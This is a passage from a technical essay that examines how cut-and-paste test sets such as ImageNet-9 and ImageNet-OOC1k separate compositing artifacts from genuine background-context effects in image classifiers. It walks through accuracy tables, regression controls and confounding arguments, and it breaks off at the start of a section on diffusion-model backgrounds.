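The grocery detectors were trained on images with paste edges and tested on images without them. The elephant experiment instead tested a detector trained on ordinary photographs on images with paste edges. A grocery detector that relies on these edges fails in a real kitchen because they are missing. A detector trained on ordinary photographs wouldn't have learned to rely on them. The elephant's outline might have no effect on it, or might disrupt the features it uses to recognise elephants. The training experiments show that networks can detect paste edges and learn from them, which makes disruption plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

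The Google result also doesn't rule out the elephant's edges as a cause of the errors, because those detectors were trained throughout on pasted objects with raw edges. A model's training history therefore matters when interpreting any cut-and-paste test. YOLOv4, for example, was trained on mosaics of several photographs with hard, straight seams between them. Classifiers trained on ImageNet-9 composites may also have learned to use paste edges.

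Settling the matter requires training models on photographs and composites whose edges vary while the scenes stay the same. Zlotnikov and colleagues provide indirect evidence. When they replaced the backgrounds of COCO photographs with a solid colour, misses rose by a relative average of 13.3% across five detectors, with individual changes ranging from a 2.7% fall to a 42.6% rise. Detectors evidently still work when objects have unfamiliar outlines, although a plain backdrop also makes an object easier to pick out, which could hide some of the harm. When they blended single objects into photographs of real places, misses rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. Blending evidently doesn't prevent heavy losses, though the new scenes and any remaining artifacts could both contribute to them.

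## Pasting objects into matching scenes as a control

An experimenter who can't remove the artifacts from composites can still compare two sets of images that both contain them. Xiao and colleagues did this with ImageNet-9, whose nine broad classes are dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish.

### Building the ImageNet-9 test sets

The researchers kept photographs with exactly one annotated bounding box, which gave them 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. They used broad classes instead of the usual 1,000 labels because too few ImageNet photographs have boxes to support that many. They then made several versions of the photographs.

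| Test set | Object | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Untouched | Untouched |
| Only-FG | Cut-out | Black |
| Only-BG-T | Tiled background covers the object's box | Untouched |
| Mixed-Same | Cut-out | Random background from the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Cut-out | Random background from a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Cut-out | Random background from the next class in the list |

Two other sets black out the object, either as a whole box (Only-BG-B) or as a silhouette (No-FG). The three mixed sets take their backgrounds from Only-BG-T, so both matched and mismatched composites may contain a tiled patch where the background's original object was.

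For the test images, the researchers removed by hand any cut-out that missed the object or included much of its original background. They also removed backgrounds that still contained an object of the class, such as a second dog. They didn't check the training images this way.

Mixed-Same controls for rough edges and leftover background because it uses the same objects, cutting and source of backgrounds as Mixed-Rand. The two differ only in how objects are paired with backgrounds.

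The contrast between the two sets is a little weaker than it sounds. Mixed-Rand picks the background's class at random, so about one composite in nine should match by chance. Some of the others are only mildly mismatched, since dogs and carnivores are separate classes and a dog looks natural in many places where a fox does. Mixed-Next avoids chance matches by always using a different class.

### Splitting a 19.9-point drop

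ResNet-50 is a convolutional network that researchers often use as a reference. The version trained on ordinary ImageNet scored 96.2% on Original, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand:

96.2 − 76.3 = (96.2 − 82.3) + (82.3 − 76.3)

19.9 = 13.9 + 6.0

The compositing drop is therefore 13.9 points and the background gap is 6.0. About 70% of the total loss occurs even when the object is pasted into a scene of its own class. Correcting for backgrounds in Mixed-Rand that match the object's class by chance would raise the gap only slightly, to about 6.8 points.

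The compositing drop was larger than the background gap in all five ImageNet-trained classifiers that Xiao and colleagues tested (11.4 to 21.3 points, compared with 6.0 to 13.6). They also trained five classifiers on a larger collection of photographs from the nine classes, and in all of these the drop was smaller than the gap (6.4 to 10.5 points, compared with 12.6 to 22.0).

Xiao and colleagues conclude that more accurate models tend to depend less on backgrounds. Their figures support this, but more accurate models also lose less accuracy to compositing. MobileNet-v3s, the weakest of the ImageNet-trained models, lost 21.3 points to compositing and 13.6 to the background, while the most accurate one lost 11.4 and 7.8. The smaller background gap may partly reflect better models' greater ability to handle pasted objects in general.

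The two parts of the drop can also change separately. Kang, Mo and Shin (2022), in *OAMixer*, trained several models that divide a picture into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. Their method weakens the exchange between patches that belong to different objects, or to an object and the background. In eight comparisons with and without the method, the background gap fell by 1.7 to 5.2 points, while the compositing drop changed by at most 1.3 points in either direction. In one small vision transformer, the gap fell from 20.1 to 14.9 points and the compositing drop rose from 9.1 to 9.5. We would expect this pattern if the gap mostly measures how much the background influences recognition of the object, and the compositing drop mostly measures something else.

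### What the 13.9 points contain

The 13.9 points can't be a fixed effect of compositing artifacts. When Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the larger nine-class collection, it lost almost the same total, 20.7 points, on the same test images with the same cut edges. But the split was nearly reversed, with 6.4 points lost to compositing and 14.3 to the background.

They looked for reasons why ImageNet training gives a smaller background gap but left the question open. One idea was that finer labels make a model rely more on the object. Dividing the nine classes into 144 reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. Another was that ImageNet is larger, but the gap stayed almost the same in a separate experiment with training sets of different sizes. Their main ResNet-50 results, however, suggest a larger effect of size. The gap was 20.2 points after training on the basic nine-class set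 and 14.3 after training on one about four times as large.

Another possible reason is that the models choose from different sets of labels. The nine classes cover 370 ImageNet labels, but an ImageNet-trained model can also choose any of the other 630, which include "lakeside" and "seashore". If those answers count as errors, a strong background can cause errors even when it matches the object. These errors would add to the compositing drop even though the scene caused them. This would also help explain why the ImageNet-trained models scored only 12% to 21% on Only-BG-T, while the nine-class models scored 42% to 46%. The 144-class experiment couldn't have detected the problem, because all 144 classes belonged to the nine groups.

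A result from Kang and colleagues fits this guess. They trained a nine-way classifier on features that a small transformer had learned from ImageNet without labels. It scored 89.7% on Mixed-Same and 78.1% on Mixed-Rand, much closer to the nine-class ResNet-50 than to the ImageNet-trained one. But the network and its training also differed, so the list of answers may not be the reason.

A matched scene may also contain less information than the original, because the classes are so broad. Three models that Xiao and colleagues trained only on pictures without objects give a rough idea of the loss. The model trained on Only-BG-T scored 49.1% on Original and 45.8% on Mixed-Same, and the other two scored 3.7 and 6.2 points lower on Mixed-Same than on Original. A matched background therefore seems nearly as useful as the original for sorting pictures into nine broad classes. A model trained on 1,000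 labels may have learned much narrower links between objects and places, and could lose more accuracy.

Those 3 to 6 points leave out the details that tie an object to its own scene, which a background-only model wouldn't miss.

### Training on the composites themselves

The appendix of *Noise or Signal* has a table of results for every combination of training set and test set, which is probably the most useful evidence in the paper for separating artifacts from context. Every model is a ResNet-50. The first two rows below show the models already discussed, and the others show models trained on the basic nine-class set or an edited version of it.

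| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Compositing drop | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Nine classes, larger set | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 6.4 | 14.3 |
| Original | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 12.2 | 20.2 |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 0.6 | 23.0 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| Mixed-Next | 52.3 | 48.5 | 53.3 | 3.8 | −4.8 |
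| Only-FG | 54.6 | 47.6 | 35.9 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

A model trained on Mixed-Same has been trained on thousands of cut edges and tiled patches, so these artifacts are familiar to it by the time it is tested. Its background gap is still 23.0 points, slightly more than the 20.2 points of the model trained on unaltered photographs. Unfamiliar artifacts therefore can't be the main cause of the gap in models of this kind. The Mixed-Same model's gap is a better measure of context effects than the photograph-trained model's, but unfamiliar artifacts could still contribute to it. The composites in Mixed-Same have matching backgrounds, so a white fringe around a polar bear on grass could be new to a model trained on such fringes only against snow.

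There is little sign that training on Mixed-Same also taught the model to rely more on the scene, though it might have, because the scene still predicted the label while the object had been roughly cut out. The model scored 41.6% on Only-BG-T, against 40.5% for the model trained on photographs.

In the same two rows, the compositing drop shrinks from 12.2 points to 0.6, mostly because accuracy on Original fell by 11 points. Accuracy on Mixed-Same hardly rose (73.8% to 74.4%). If unfamiliar edges had lowered the photograph-trained model's accuracy on composites by 12 points, one would expect training on such edges to raise it by more than 0.6.

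The composites may just be harder to classify. Damage to the objects doesn't seem to be enough to explain it, since a model trained and tested on cut-outs against black scored 84.2%, almost as high as the photograph-trained model on photographs. However, the black background makes the object's outline very easy to see. Alternatively, composites may be worse training material, and this harm may have cancelled a real benefit from familiarity. The results in the table are consistent with both explanations.

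Training on Mixed-Rand raises accuracy on Mixed-Rand from 53.6% to 71.5% and eliminates the background gap. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to weaker reliance on the background, because random pairing removes the link between scene and class. But the training also makes the model familiar with compositing artifacts, so the 18-point improvement, taken alone, could come from either change.

Training on Mixed-Same makes the pasting artifacts familiar but keeps the link between scene and class. A model trained this way scored 51.4% on Mixed-Rand, 2 points below the model trained on photographs. Familiarity alone therefore brought no improvement, and nearly all of the 18 points seem to depend on breaking the link. A complete test would also need a model trained on real photographs of objects in random kinds of places, which would break the link without any pasting.

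In the table, the model trained on Mixed-Rand scores 73.2% on Original, nearly 13 points less than the model trained on photographs. Xiao and colleagues present this drop as a tradeoff for robustness to backgrounds. But the Mixed-Same model loses 11 points while still relying on the scene, so most of the drop seems to come from training on composites at all, as with the grocery detectors trained on plain pastes.

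The Mixed-Next model was trained on images whose background reliably indicated the wrong class, always the next one in the list. It scored 4.8 points higher on random backgrounds than on matched ones, and its 8.2% on Only-BG-T was below the 11.1% expected from guessing. All three mixed training sets contain cut-outs and tiled backgrounds, yet the gap between accuracy on matched and random backgrounds was 23.0 points, about zero or negative, depending on how the training set paired scenes with labels. These differences are hard to explain unless the models learned a link between scene and class.

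The Mixed-Rand model's scores also help show whether the artifacts are equally severe in the two test sets, which is the first condition for trusting a background gap. If mismatched composites hid or damaged the object more, even a model that ignored scenes should do worse on them. The Mixed-Rand model scored 71.3% on matched composites, 71.5% on random ones and 71.1% on Mixed-Next. So the object is about equally recognisable in all three, at least for a model that has learned to cope with clashing edges. A model trained on photographs hasn't, so a bright fringe on a dark background may still disrupt it more than one that blends in.

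Human ratings of the composites could help with that remaining doubt. In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) pasted ImageNet objects onto real scenes, textures, plain colours and noise, and collected human annotations of quality. Researchers could use such ratings to compare matched and mismatched composites that look equally well made.

### How an object's size leaks into the background

The last row of the table is a reason to be cautious about the control. The Only-FG model was trained only on cut-outs against black, so it should not have learned which scenes go with which objects, yet it has a background gap of 11.8 points.

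The most likely explanation is the size leak described earlier, which let this model score about 23% on pictures with the object's box removed. The model trained on Mixed-Rand learned much less from this leak, scoring about 15%. Xiao and colleagues think objects' sizes may be harder to learn when the background is cluttered.

They cite this leak as a reason to compare Mixed-Rand with Mixed-Same instead of Original. The comparison holds the pasted object's size constant, since the object is the same in both sets, but not the size of the hole in the background. In Mixed-Same, the background comes from another picture of the same class, so its tiled patch may be about as large as objects of that class usually are. In Mixed-Rand, the patch has the dimensions of some other class's object. A model that can use the patch's dimensions gets a correct clue in Mixed-Same and usually a false one in Mixed-Rand,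 and the difference counts towards the background gap.

Leftover background is another possible explanation. Nobody cleaned the training cut-outs by hand, so a fish may have kept a rim of blue water, and the model may have learned to associate blue with fish. It would then have learned a little about scenes after all. Some animals also resemble their habitats, so a texture the model learned from a lizard may also appear in the sand of a matched background.

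It's unclear how much these leaks add to the gaps of other models. The Mixed-Rand model has no gap on the same test, so the leaks matter only for a model that has learned to use them. A model trained on photographs has many better clues and may not use the size of a tiled patch.

Silhouettes also reveal information about the object. The ResNet-50 trained on the larger nine-class set scored 34.0% when a black box covered the object and 55.8% when a black silhouette did. The silhouette leaves more of the background visible, which explains some of the difference, but it also shows the outline of a bird or a guitar. "Background-only" accuracy can therefore depend a good deal on the object's shape.

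### Two figures without a matched control

Xiao and colleagues report that about 35% of their test images need the background for a correct answer. They counted an image if the photograph-trained model was right on the original and wrong on the Mixed-Rand version. This count leaves out their own control, Mixed-Same. The model's accuracy fell by 32.4 points from the originals to Mixed-Rand, but 12.2 of those points were already lost on Mixed-Same. Some images in the 35% must therefore have failed for reasons other than a wrong scene, and a count based on the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand would be nearer 20%.

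The better-known figure is 87.5%, which Xiao and colleagues round to 88% in the abstract of the conference version. It is the share of objects for which they found at least one background that made the model predict the background's class. For example, a dog counts if any flower background from the insect class makes the model classify the image as "insect".

This is a search for the worst case, so it gives little evidence of how often an ordinary change of scene causes an error. With 450 test images per class, the other eight classes could supply 3,600 backgrounds for each object. If each background had a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing the required error through an accident of edges or lighting, independently of the others, about 97% of objects would have at least one background that produced it. Such a search will also tend to select the composites with the most disruptive artifacts, if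 there are any.

There are better reasons to think that the scenes contributed. Damage to the object could produce any wrong answer, but here an error counted only if the model answered with the background's own class. Some backgrounds also caused such errors for many objects. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that weren't insects. Those objects varied in outline and lighting but shared the same background.

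So the 52% is more informative than the 87.5%, although it describes the extreme end of a long tail. A useful control for the 87.5% would be to repeat the search among backgrounds from the object's own class, counting any wrong answer. If most objects were also misclassified on at least one of these matched backgrounds, the 87.5% would mainly reflect the number of attempts.

### Following the same cut-out through the network

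Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand contain the same objects, so researchers can also compare them picture by picture. This doesn't change the average gap, but it shows more closely how a background affects a particular answer. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, paired the two versions of each picture, keeping a pair only if the object and its position were the same. They then examined where in the network the background has its effect.

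They ran both versions through a classifier and saved the features that each layer computed. Next they reran the matched version, but at one chosen layer they replaced the features at the background's positions with those from the random-background version. They compared the result with the effect of changing the whole background in the picture:

recovered share = (fall in score after replacing the features) / (fall in score after changing the picture)

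The score is for the class the model originally chose. Suppose it is 8 with the matched background and 4 with the random one. If replacing the background features at an early layer lowers the score to 4.4, the recovered share is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If replacing them at a late layer lowers it only to 7.6, the share is 0.1, and the matched background must be affecting the answer through features stored elsewhere.

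In late layers, the recovered share was usually low. It fell to 0.2 or less and stayed there for at least three of the layers tested in 83.8% of the ImageNet-9 pairs for ResNet-50 and 87.1% for a vision transformer. This typically began about two thirds of the way through the network. By then, information from the background has probably spread into the features at the object's position, much as Rosenfeld and colleagues suspected when they wrote of feature interference. These percentages cover only pairs in which changing the background clearly affected the score, because Wang and Lu discarded the rest.

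Pairing still doesn't make the cut edges equally visible on both backgrounds, so Wang and Lu inspected 100 pairs from each dataset for faults such as halos and seams. Their control experiments also used a sham edit, which swaps one background for another of the same type, as a matched composite does. Sham edits didn't produce the same pattern across the layers.

For ImageNet-9 they used Only-FG as a second reference, since it removes the scene without putting another natural one in its place. ResNet-50 scored 72.8% on Mixed-Same, 60.1% on Only-FG and 58.7% on Mixed-Rand. The background gap of 14.1 points therefore consists mostly of a loss that also occurs when there is no scene at all. The vision transformer had a gap of 13.1 points and a similar split. On this evidence, a wrong scene does little more harm than a missing one. (Both models scored below 80% on Original, far less than the 96.2%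 of Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, so it's safer to compare scores within each study than across them.)

The gap between matched and random scenes divides more evenly in Xiao and colleagues' results. Their ResNet-50 trained on the larger nine-class set scored 89.9% on Mixed-Same, 84.1% on Only-FG and 75.6% on Mixed-Rand. Compared with the black background, accuracy was about 6 points higher with the matched scene and about 8.5 points lower with the random one. But the black background adds a hard outline and is probably rare in the training photographs, so neither study shows exactly how much of the gap is help from the right scene and how much is harm from the wrong one.

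Wang and Lu also added a small corrective network that rebuilds the features at the background's positions before their influence spreads. It reduced ResNet-50's background gap from 14.1 to 7.7 points and raised accuracy by 6.0 points on Mixed-Rand and 4.9 points on Only-FG. They take the similar gains as a sign that the result doesn't depend on one particular replacement background. But Only-FG has no misleading scene to correct, so much of the benefit there must come from repairing something else, perhaps the unfamiliar black field or the cut edge. Mixed-Rand has the same cut edges, so part of its improvement could have the same source.

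## Varying the degree of mismatch and adjusting for artifacts

The background gap that Xiao and colleagues measured compares only two conditions, a matched scene and a random one. A graded test compares many degrees of mismatch. For example, a cow might be easiest to recognise in a pasture, harder at the edge of a wood and hardest in a kitchen. An explanation then has to account for the accuracy at every degree of mismatch.

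### The dose-response argument

Epidemiologists reason the same way about doses. Austin Bradford Hill, known for his list of considerations for judging cause and effect, thought the case against cigarettes was much stronger because deaths from lung cancer rose in line with the number smoked per day. In a cut-and-paste test, the dose is the mismatch between object and scene, and the response is the loss of accuracy. The pasted cow has a cut edge in every scene. If the edge lowers accuracy equally in all of them, a steady fall in accuracy as the mismatch grows must have another cause.

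The argument fails if the artifacts get worse as the mismatch grows. In *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020) warn that a dose-response pattern can easily arise from confounding, in which a third factor affects both the dose and the outcome. In their simplified example, tuberculosis rises with alcohol consumption, but overcrowded housing may be driving both. Similarly, if edges became harsher as scenes became less suitable, the edges could cause a drop in recognition that looked like an effect of the scene. A graded test therefore has to check the artifacts at every degree of mismatch.

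### Measuring how far an object is from a scene

Bersch and colleagues built a graded test called ImageNet-OOC1k. They chose 260 inpainted backgrounds from 26 groups, such as snow, road and the inside of a house. They then pasted in up to four cut-out objects from each of 918 ImageNet classes, producing 953,862 composites. Each background received objects from nearly the whole range of mismatch, and the same cut-outs appeared in all kinds of scene.

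They took their measure of mismatch from the classifiers' final layers. That layer holds a list of weights for each class, and a class's score is high when the features of the picture line up with its weights. Two classes with similar weights therefore respond to similar features. If *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ are the lists for classes *i* and *j*, the distance between the classes is:

*D*ᵢⱼ = 1 − (*u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ) / (‖*u*ᵢ‖ ‖*u*ⱼ‖)

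The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, so the distance is 0.04. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it is zero, so the distance is 1. Bersch and colleagues computed these distances in ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they then ranked the classes by their distance from the class of the object originally there.

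The rank thus measures the distance between two objects, not between an object and a place. A living room that once contained a television counts as close to any object that classifiers treat as similar to a television, whether or not people keep that object in living rooms.

Accuracy fell with distance in all 35 models tested, which included convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. It dropped by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the 25 nearest ranks and the 25 farthest, with an average drop of 14.46. The median fitted slope, 0.93 points per 100 ranks, would add up to only about 9 points over the whole range, so accuracy must fall faster near one or both ends.

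### Looking for artifacts that grow with distance

The software placed and adjusted the objects without reference to distance, but the composites' properties could still vary with distance, for instance if the classes far from most backgrounds happen to have ragged outlines. Bersch and colleagues therefore measured 18 properties of the composites, covering placement, size and the shape of the cut-out. No property's correlation with distance rank exceeded 0.027 in magnitude. The strongest correlation was for outline complexity, with outlines becoming slightly simpler as distance increased.

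They also estimated how much each property could have contributed to the decline. They took the change in its average between the nearest and farthest ranks and multiplied it by the change in accuracy that goes with one unit of the property. For example, the object's bounding box shrank from 20.5% of the picture to 20.2%, which would account for 0.38 of the 14.46 points. No other property had a larger estimated share of the decline, and several worked against it. (The properties overlap, so the estimates can't be added up.)

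These low correlations are reassuring, though random placement should produce them. Bersch and colleagues next fitted a regression for each model, using the distance rank to predict whether the model classified a composite correctly. They then added controls one group at a time.

| What the regression includes | Median slope (points per 100 ranks) | Median share of slope remaining |
|---|---|---|
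| Distance rank only | −0.929 | 100% |
| Plus placement and size | −0.979 | 105.5% |
| Plus a baseline for each background | −0.977 | 104.4% |
| Plus a baseline for each cut-out | −0.608 | 66.5% |
| Object-only accuracy instead of cut-out baselines | −0.782 | 87.1% |

Statisticians call these baselines fixed effects. Because each cut-out has its own, the regression can treat some cut-outs as easier than others in general, and the slope depends on how results for the same cut-out vary with distance.

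In an invented example, a model recognises an easy cut-out 90% of the time in near scenes and 84% in far ones, and a hard cut-out 50% and 44% of the time, so each loses 6 points. If three quarters of the near composites contain the easy cut-out and three quarters of the far ones contain the hard one, average accuracy falls from 80% to 54%. Of that 26-point decline, 20 points come from the changing mix of objects. The fixed effects remove those 20 points, leaving the 6-point decline for each cut-out.

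In the real data, the slope stayed negative for all 35 models under every set of controls, with 95% confidence intervals entirely below zero. Bersch and colleagues also estimated adjusted accuracy separately for each group of 25 ranks, which avoids assuming a straight line. In that analysis, the average decline was 9.93 points instead of 14.46.

None of these controls measures the cut edge, so they rebuilt a separate sample of 30,000 composites from 3,000 cut-outs and measured the jumps in brightness and colour across each object's outline, relative to the same part of the background before the paste. Adding these measures to the other controls changed the median slope on this sample from −0.585 to −0.583 points per 100 ranks. Edge jumps of the kind they measured therefore explain almost none of the decline, but they could still lower accuracy by the same amount at every distance, which would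 not change the slope.

### The missing third

About a third of the slope disappears once each cut-out has its own baseline. The simplest explanation, as in the invented example, is that cut-outs which are hard to recognise anywhere appear more often at long distances. That part of the raw decline would then come from differences between objects, rather than from a context effect or a compositing artifact.

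Some of it could still be a context effect. The regression assumes that distance harms recognition of every cut-out equally. If the classes that are far from most backgrounds also depend most on a familiar scene, their low baselines would include some of the harm from unfamiliar scenes. I would treat 9.93 points as the better estimate of the decline that goes with distance, but not as a strict lower or upper limit.

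The last row of the table replaces the baselines with a direct measure of difficulty, each model's accuracy on the same cut-out against plain black, plain white and noise. After this adjustment, 87.1% of the slope remains, compared with 66.5% when adjusting for the baselines. One reason may be that three right-or-wrong answers are a crude measure of how hard a cut-out is. Shimonovich and colleagues describe this problem as residual confounding, where adjusting for a poorly measured factor removes only part of its influence. Another possibility is that some cut-outs are easy to recognise on a plain field but hard to pick out of any natural scene.

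The plain backgrounds also give some evidence about edges. A dark object has a faint outline on black and a strong one on white. Yet in each of the 35 models, average accuracy differed little between black backgrounds, white backgrounds and blotchy noise with strong coarse patterns and weak fine ones. The strength of the outline therefore seems to matter little on average, although losses for dark objects could cancel gains for bright ones.

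A plain background isn't neutral, however. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that blacking out parts of a picture pushes predictions towards unrelated classes and makes it harder for a model to use what remains. How much accuracy drops also depends on the model. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) tested a classifier built from an image generator, which picks the label whose description gives the smallest error over all the pixels. Removing the background lowered its accuracy from 91.43% to 81.30%, but an OpenCLIP model scored 97.14% without backgrounds, about the same as on the unaltered pictures.

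### Artifacts that the adjustment could miss

Baselines for backgrounds and cut-outs remove the average effect of a background or cut-out, but not effects specific to a pair, such as how well the object's lighting and texture match the scene. Suitable scenes tend to match the object in both appearance and meaning, and Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two. Their edge measures capture differences at the object's outline, but not shadows that fall in the wrong direction or a sharp object in a blurred scene. Similar texture could also camouflage an object in a suitable scene, which would make the measured decline too small.

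Experiments with people show how hard it is to separate the effect of a background's appearance from the effect of its meaning. In *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, Lauer, Schmidt and Võ (2021) had people name objects shown on scenes, on materials associated with scenes, and on scrambled versions of those materials. Whether the object suited its background made a clear difference on scenes and none on scrambled materials. On intact materials, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). Simple colour and texture statistics were therefore not enough to produce the effect in people, but a recognisable surface such as sand has both a distinctive appearance and a meaning.

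An artifact can also change the slope of the accuracy curve even if it is equally severe at every distance. Suppose that inpainting leaves a trace of the television it removed, and that this trace biases the network towards "television" and similar classes. The trace is the same whatever the experimenter pastes in, but it reduces accuracy less for a computer screen than for a goat. Accuracy would then fall with distance even if the living room itself had no influence. A baseline for each background wouldn't remove this effect, because its size depends on the pasted object. Bersch and colleagues found that automatic inpainting often left parts of the object behind, so they supervised the inpainting and kept only backgrounds that passed a visual inspection. This reduced the risk, but a network may still detect traces that a person misses.

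The adjustment also can't rule out that rough cutting makes recognition depend more on the scene, which would steepen the decline even if the cutting damaged every object equally. Bersch and colleagues' regressions estimate one slope for all composites. Letting the slope vary with the harshness of the edge would show whether an unsuitable scene hurts recognition more when the object is badly pasted. Repeating the same pairings with and without blending would test this more directly.

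The slope also does not explain why accuracy is lower in the nearest scenes than on the original photographs. That gap includes any loss of accuracy that is the same at every distance, such as the loss caused by a cut edge or a floating object.

### What the distance axis measures

Using classifiers to define the distance and then testing classifiers along it could be circular. Eight of the ten classifiers that supplied weights were also among the 35 tested. They declined by 15.4 points on average, compared with 13.3 for the 21 models from families that supplied none, so direct overlap explains little of the decline. Bersch and colleagues also ranked the composites by each classifier's weights separately. Seven of the eight overlapping models declined about as much on average with their own weights (11.4 points) as with other models' weights (11.1 points). The eighth, ResNet-101, declined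 much more with its own weights, but so did the other 34 models when the composites were ranked by ResNet-101's weights.

They then tried axes built without the original ten classifiers. Three came from DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE, networks that learn from images without labels. For each, the researchers trained only a new final layer on ImageNet labels and took the distances from its weights. For two others, they compared example photographs of the classes directly, using DINOv2's features.

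| Source of the distances | Average fall in accuracy, nearest to farthest |
|---|---|
| Ten original classifiers | 14.46 points |
| New final layer on DINOv1 | 8.11 points |
| New final layer on DINOv2 | 10.19 points |
| New final layer on MAE | 12.46 points |
| Photograph comparison, best match | 2.24-point rise |
| Photograph comparison, five best matches | 2.09-point rise |

The curves for photograph comparison and for WordNet, a dictionary-like database that links words by kind, were U-shaped. With distances between class names in CLIP's text features, average accuracy fell and then rose above its starting value, though CLIP's own accuracy declined overall.

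A little algebra suggests why classifier weights behave differently. Suppose a background that once held a television still contributes features *f* that suggest a television. It adds *u*ₜᵥ · *f* to the score for "television" and *u*ᵢ · *f* to the score for the pasted object's class. The background therefore favors "television" over the correct class by (*u*ₜᵥ − *u*ᵢ) · *f*, which is small when the two lists of weights are alike and tends to grow as they diverge. This is only a sketch, because real networks don't simply add up features from object and background, but it means that the axis roughly ranks objects by how much such a background should hurt their recognition.

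The decline is therefore good evidence that backgrounds bias answers towards the classes they used to contain. It is weaker evidence that accuracy falls steadily as an object becomes more out of place in the ordinary sense. The other axes don't settle that question either. For example, a surfboard and a gull are far apart in WordNet, although both belong at the beach.

An axis based on which things appear together would be closer to the definition of context used here. Liao, Zhang and Chen (2022) describe one in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*. They use scene-recognition software to list what each photograph contains, then link two items by the share of photographs containing the first that also contain the second. Starting from "sky" and "tree", their method reaches items such as "water" and, with further steps, less closely related scenes. In a later version,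 Liao and Chen (2025) report that selecting scenes this way balances diversity and consistency of human annotations better than random sampling. Ranking the ImageNet-OOC1k composites by the same method would test whether the decline depends on classifier weights.

Merlo and colleagues graded the fit between object and scene by the similarity of their names. Accuracy was higher for objects closely related to the scene, but LLaVA-OneVision, the model they studied in depth, did barely better with moderately related objects (38.3%) than with loosely related ones (37.6%), so accuracy seems to drop once rather than decline steadily as the fit worsens. The objects differed between the three groups, and the missing third in ImageNet-OOC1k shows how much such differences can matter.

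People's responses may not change steadily as objects fit a scene less well. *Exploring the Semantic-Inconsistency Effect in Scenes* tracked the eye movements of 21 adults and found that they looked more at objects that fitted a scene very well or very badly than at those in between. If recognition recovers at the highest degree of mismatch, the recovery could therefore be real, because very odd objects stand out, or it could occur because the objects tested there are easier to recognize. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* cites a similar argument about J-shaped curves in medicine, where the dose may cause one part of the curve and confounding another.

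### Backgrounds where accuracy rises with distance

The steady decline is an average over backgrounds. When Bersch and colleagues examined the 260 backgrounds individually, accuracy tended to fall with distance in 184 and rise in 76. The strongest declines were mostly in nature scenes, while flat or rising curves were more common in scenes with roads, rooms and other human surroundings. Bersch and colleagues hypothesize that nature scenes create stronger expectations about what belongs there.

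Differences between objects could produce the same pattern. The objects nearest to a background that once held a bird are mostly other animals, and the farthest are probably manufactured things. For a background that once held a television, the order is roughly reversed. If animals are easier to recognise as cut-outs, accuracy will fall with distance in the first scene and rise in the second, even if neither scene affects recognition. The curves for single backgrounds can't rule this out because they don't adjust for the difficulty of each cut-out. A simple check would be to subtract each cut-out's average accuracy before drawing the curves.

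### Object evidence inside a vision transformer

If pasting had ruined the objects, we would expect to find little sign of them inside the network. Bersch and colleagues looked for such signs in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides each picture into 196 patches. A separate summary token gathers information from the patches, and the final layer turns it into an answer. Applying the same layer to a single patch shows which class that patch most supports.

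They did this for 75,000 composites and called an error "found-but-lost" if at least 20 patches favoured the correct class, and "no detection" otherwise. ViT-B/16 classified 57.2% of the composites correctly. Another 14.1% were found-but-lost errors, and the remaining 28.7% were no-detection errors.

In the found-but-lost errors, an average of about 54 patches favoured the correct class, although a typical object covers only about 20. The correct label was among the model's top five answers 98.7% of the time. Pasting therefore left plenty of evidence of what these objects were. In the last layer, that evidence grew stronger in the patches while the summary token moved away from the correct class. Bersch and colleagues interpret this as a failure to combine the evidence, but they haven't established its cause.

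The frequency of these errors changed only modestly with distance, and no-detection errors accounted for most of the decline. In those, only three or four patches favoured the correct class by the end, and the correct label was in the top five 37% of the time. A badly damaged cut-out could give the same result.

The same cut-outs appear in near and far scenes, so damage to the cut-out alone can't explain why such errors become more common with distance. An unsuitable scene might suppress the object's features, because by the last layer every patch has exchanged information with the rest of the picture. A clash of light or texture between a particular object and scene might also suppress them, and patch counts don't distinguish between the two causes. The threshold also makes small objects harder to detect. An object that covers 10 patches could be correctly identified in all of them and still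 count as undetected.

Bersch and colleagues also tested whether they could recover the lost answers. They swapped the model's first and second choices if the scores were close, if the patches favouring the second choice formed a tighter cluster, and if the two classes weren't near neighbours. This corrected 4,705 errors and made 456 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 5.7 points. They had chosen the thresholds on the same images, and four other transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points with those thresholds. In ViT-B/16, accuracy improved at every distance, including in the nearest scenes, so the failure to combine evidence isn't specific to objects in unsuitable surroundings.

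## Replacing or altering the background with diffusion models

Bersch and colleagues' adjustments can only account for artifacts that somebody thought to measure. Another approach is to leave the object where it is and have a diffusion model, the kind of network behind most image generators, produce a new background around it. Because the model creates the background to fit the object, there should be less of a seam than when combining two finished photographs.

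### How a diffusion model fills in a background

A diffusion model learns to make pictures by learning to remove noise from them. During training, a computer mixes a photograph with random noise, and the network has to predict the noise. The mixture at step *t* is:

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ × photograph + √(1 − *a*ₜ) × noise

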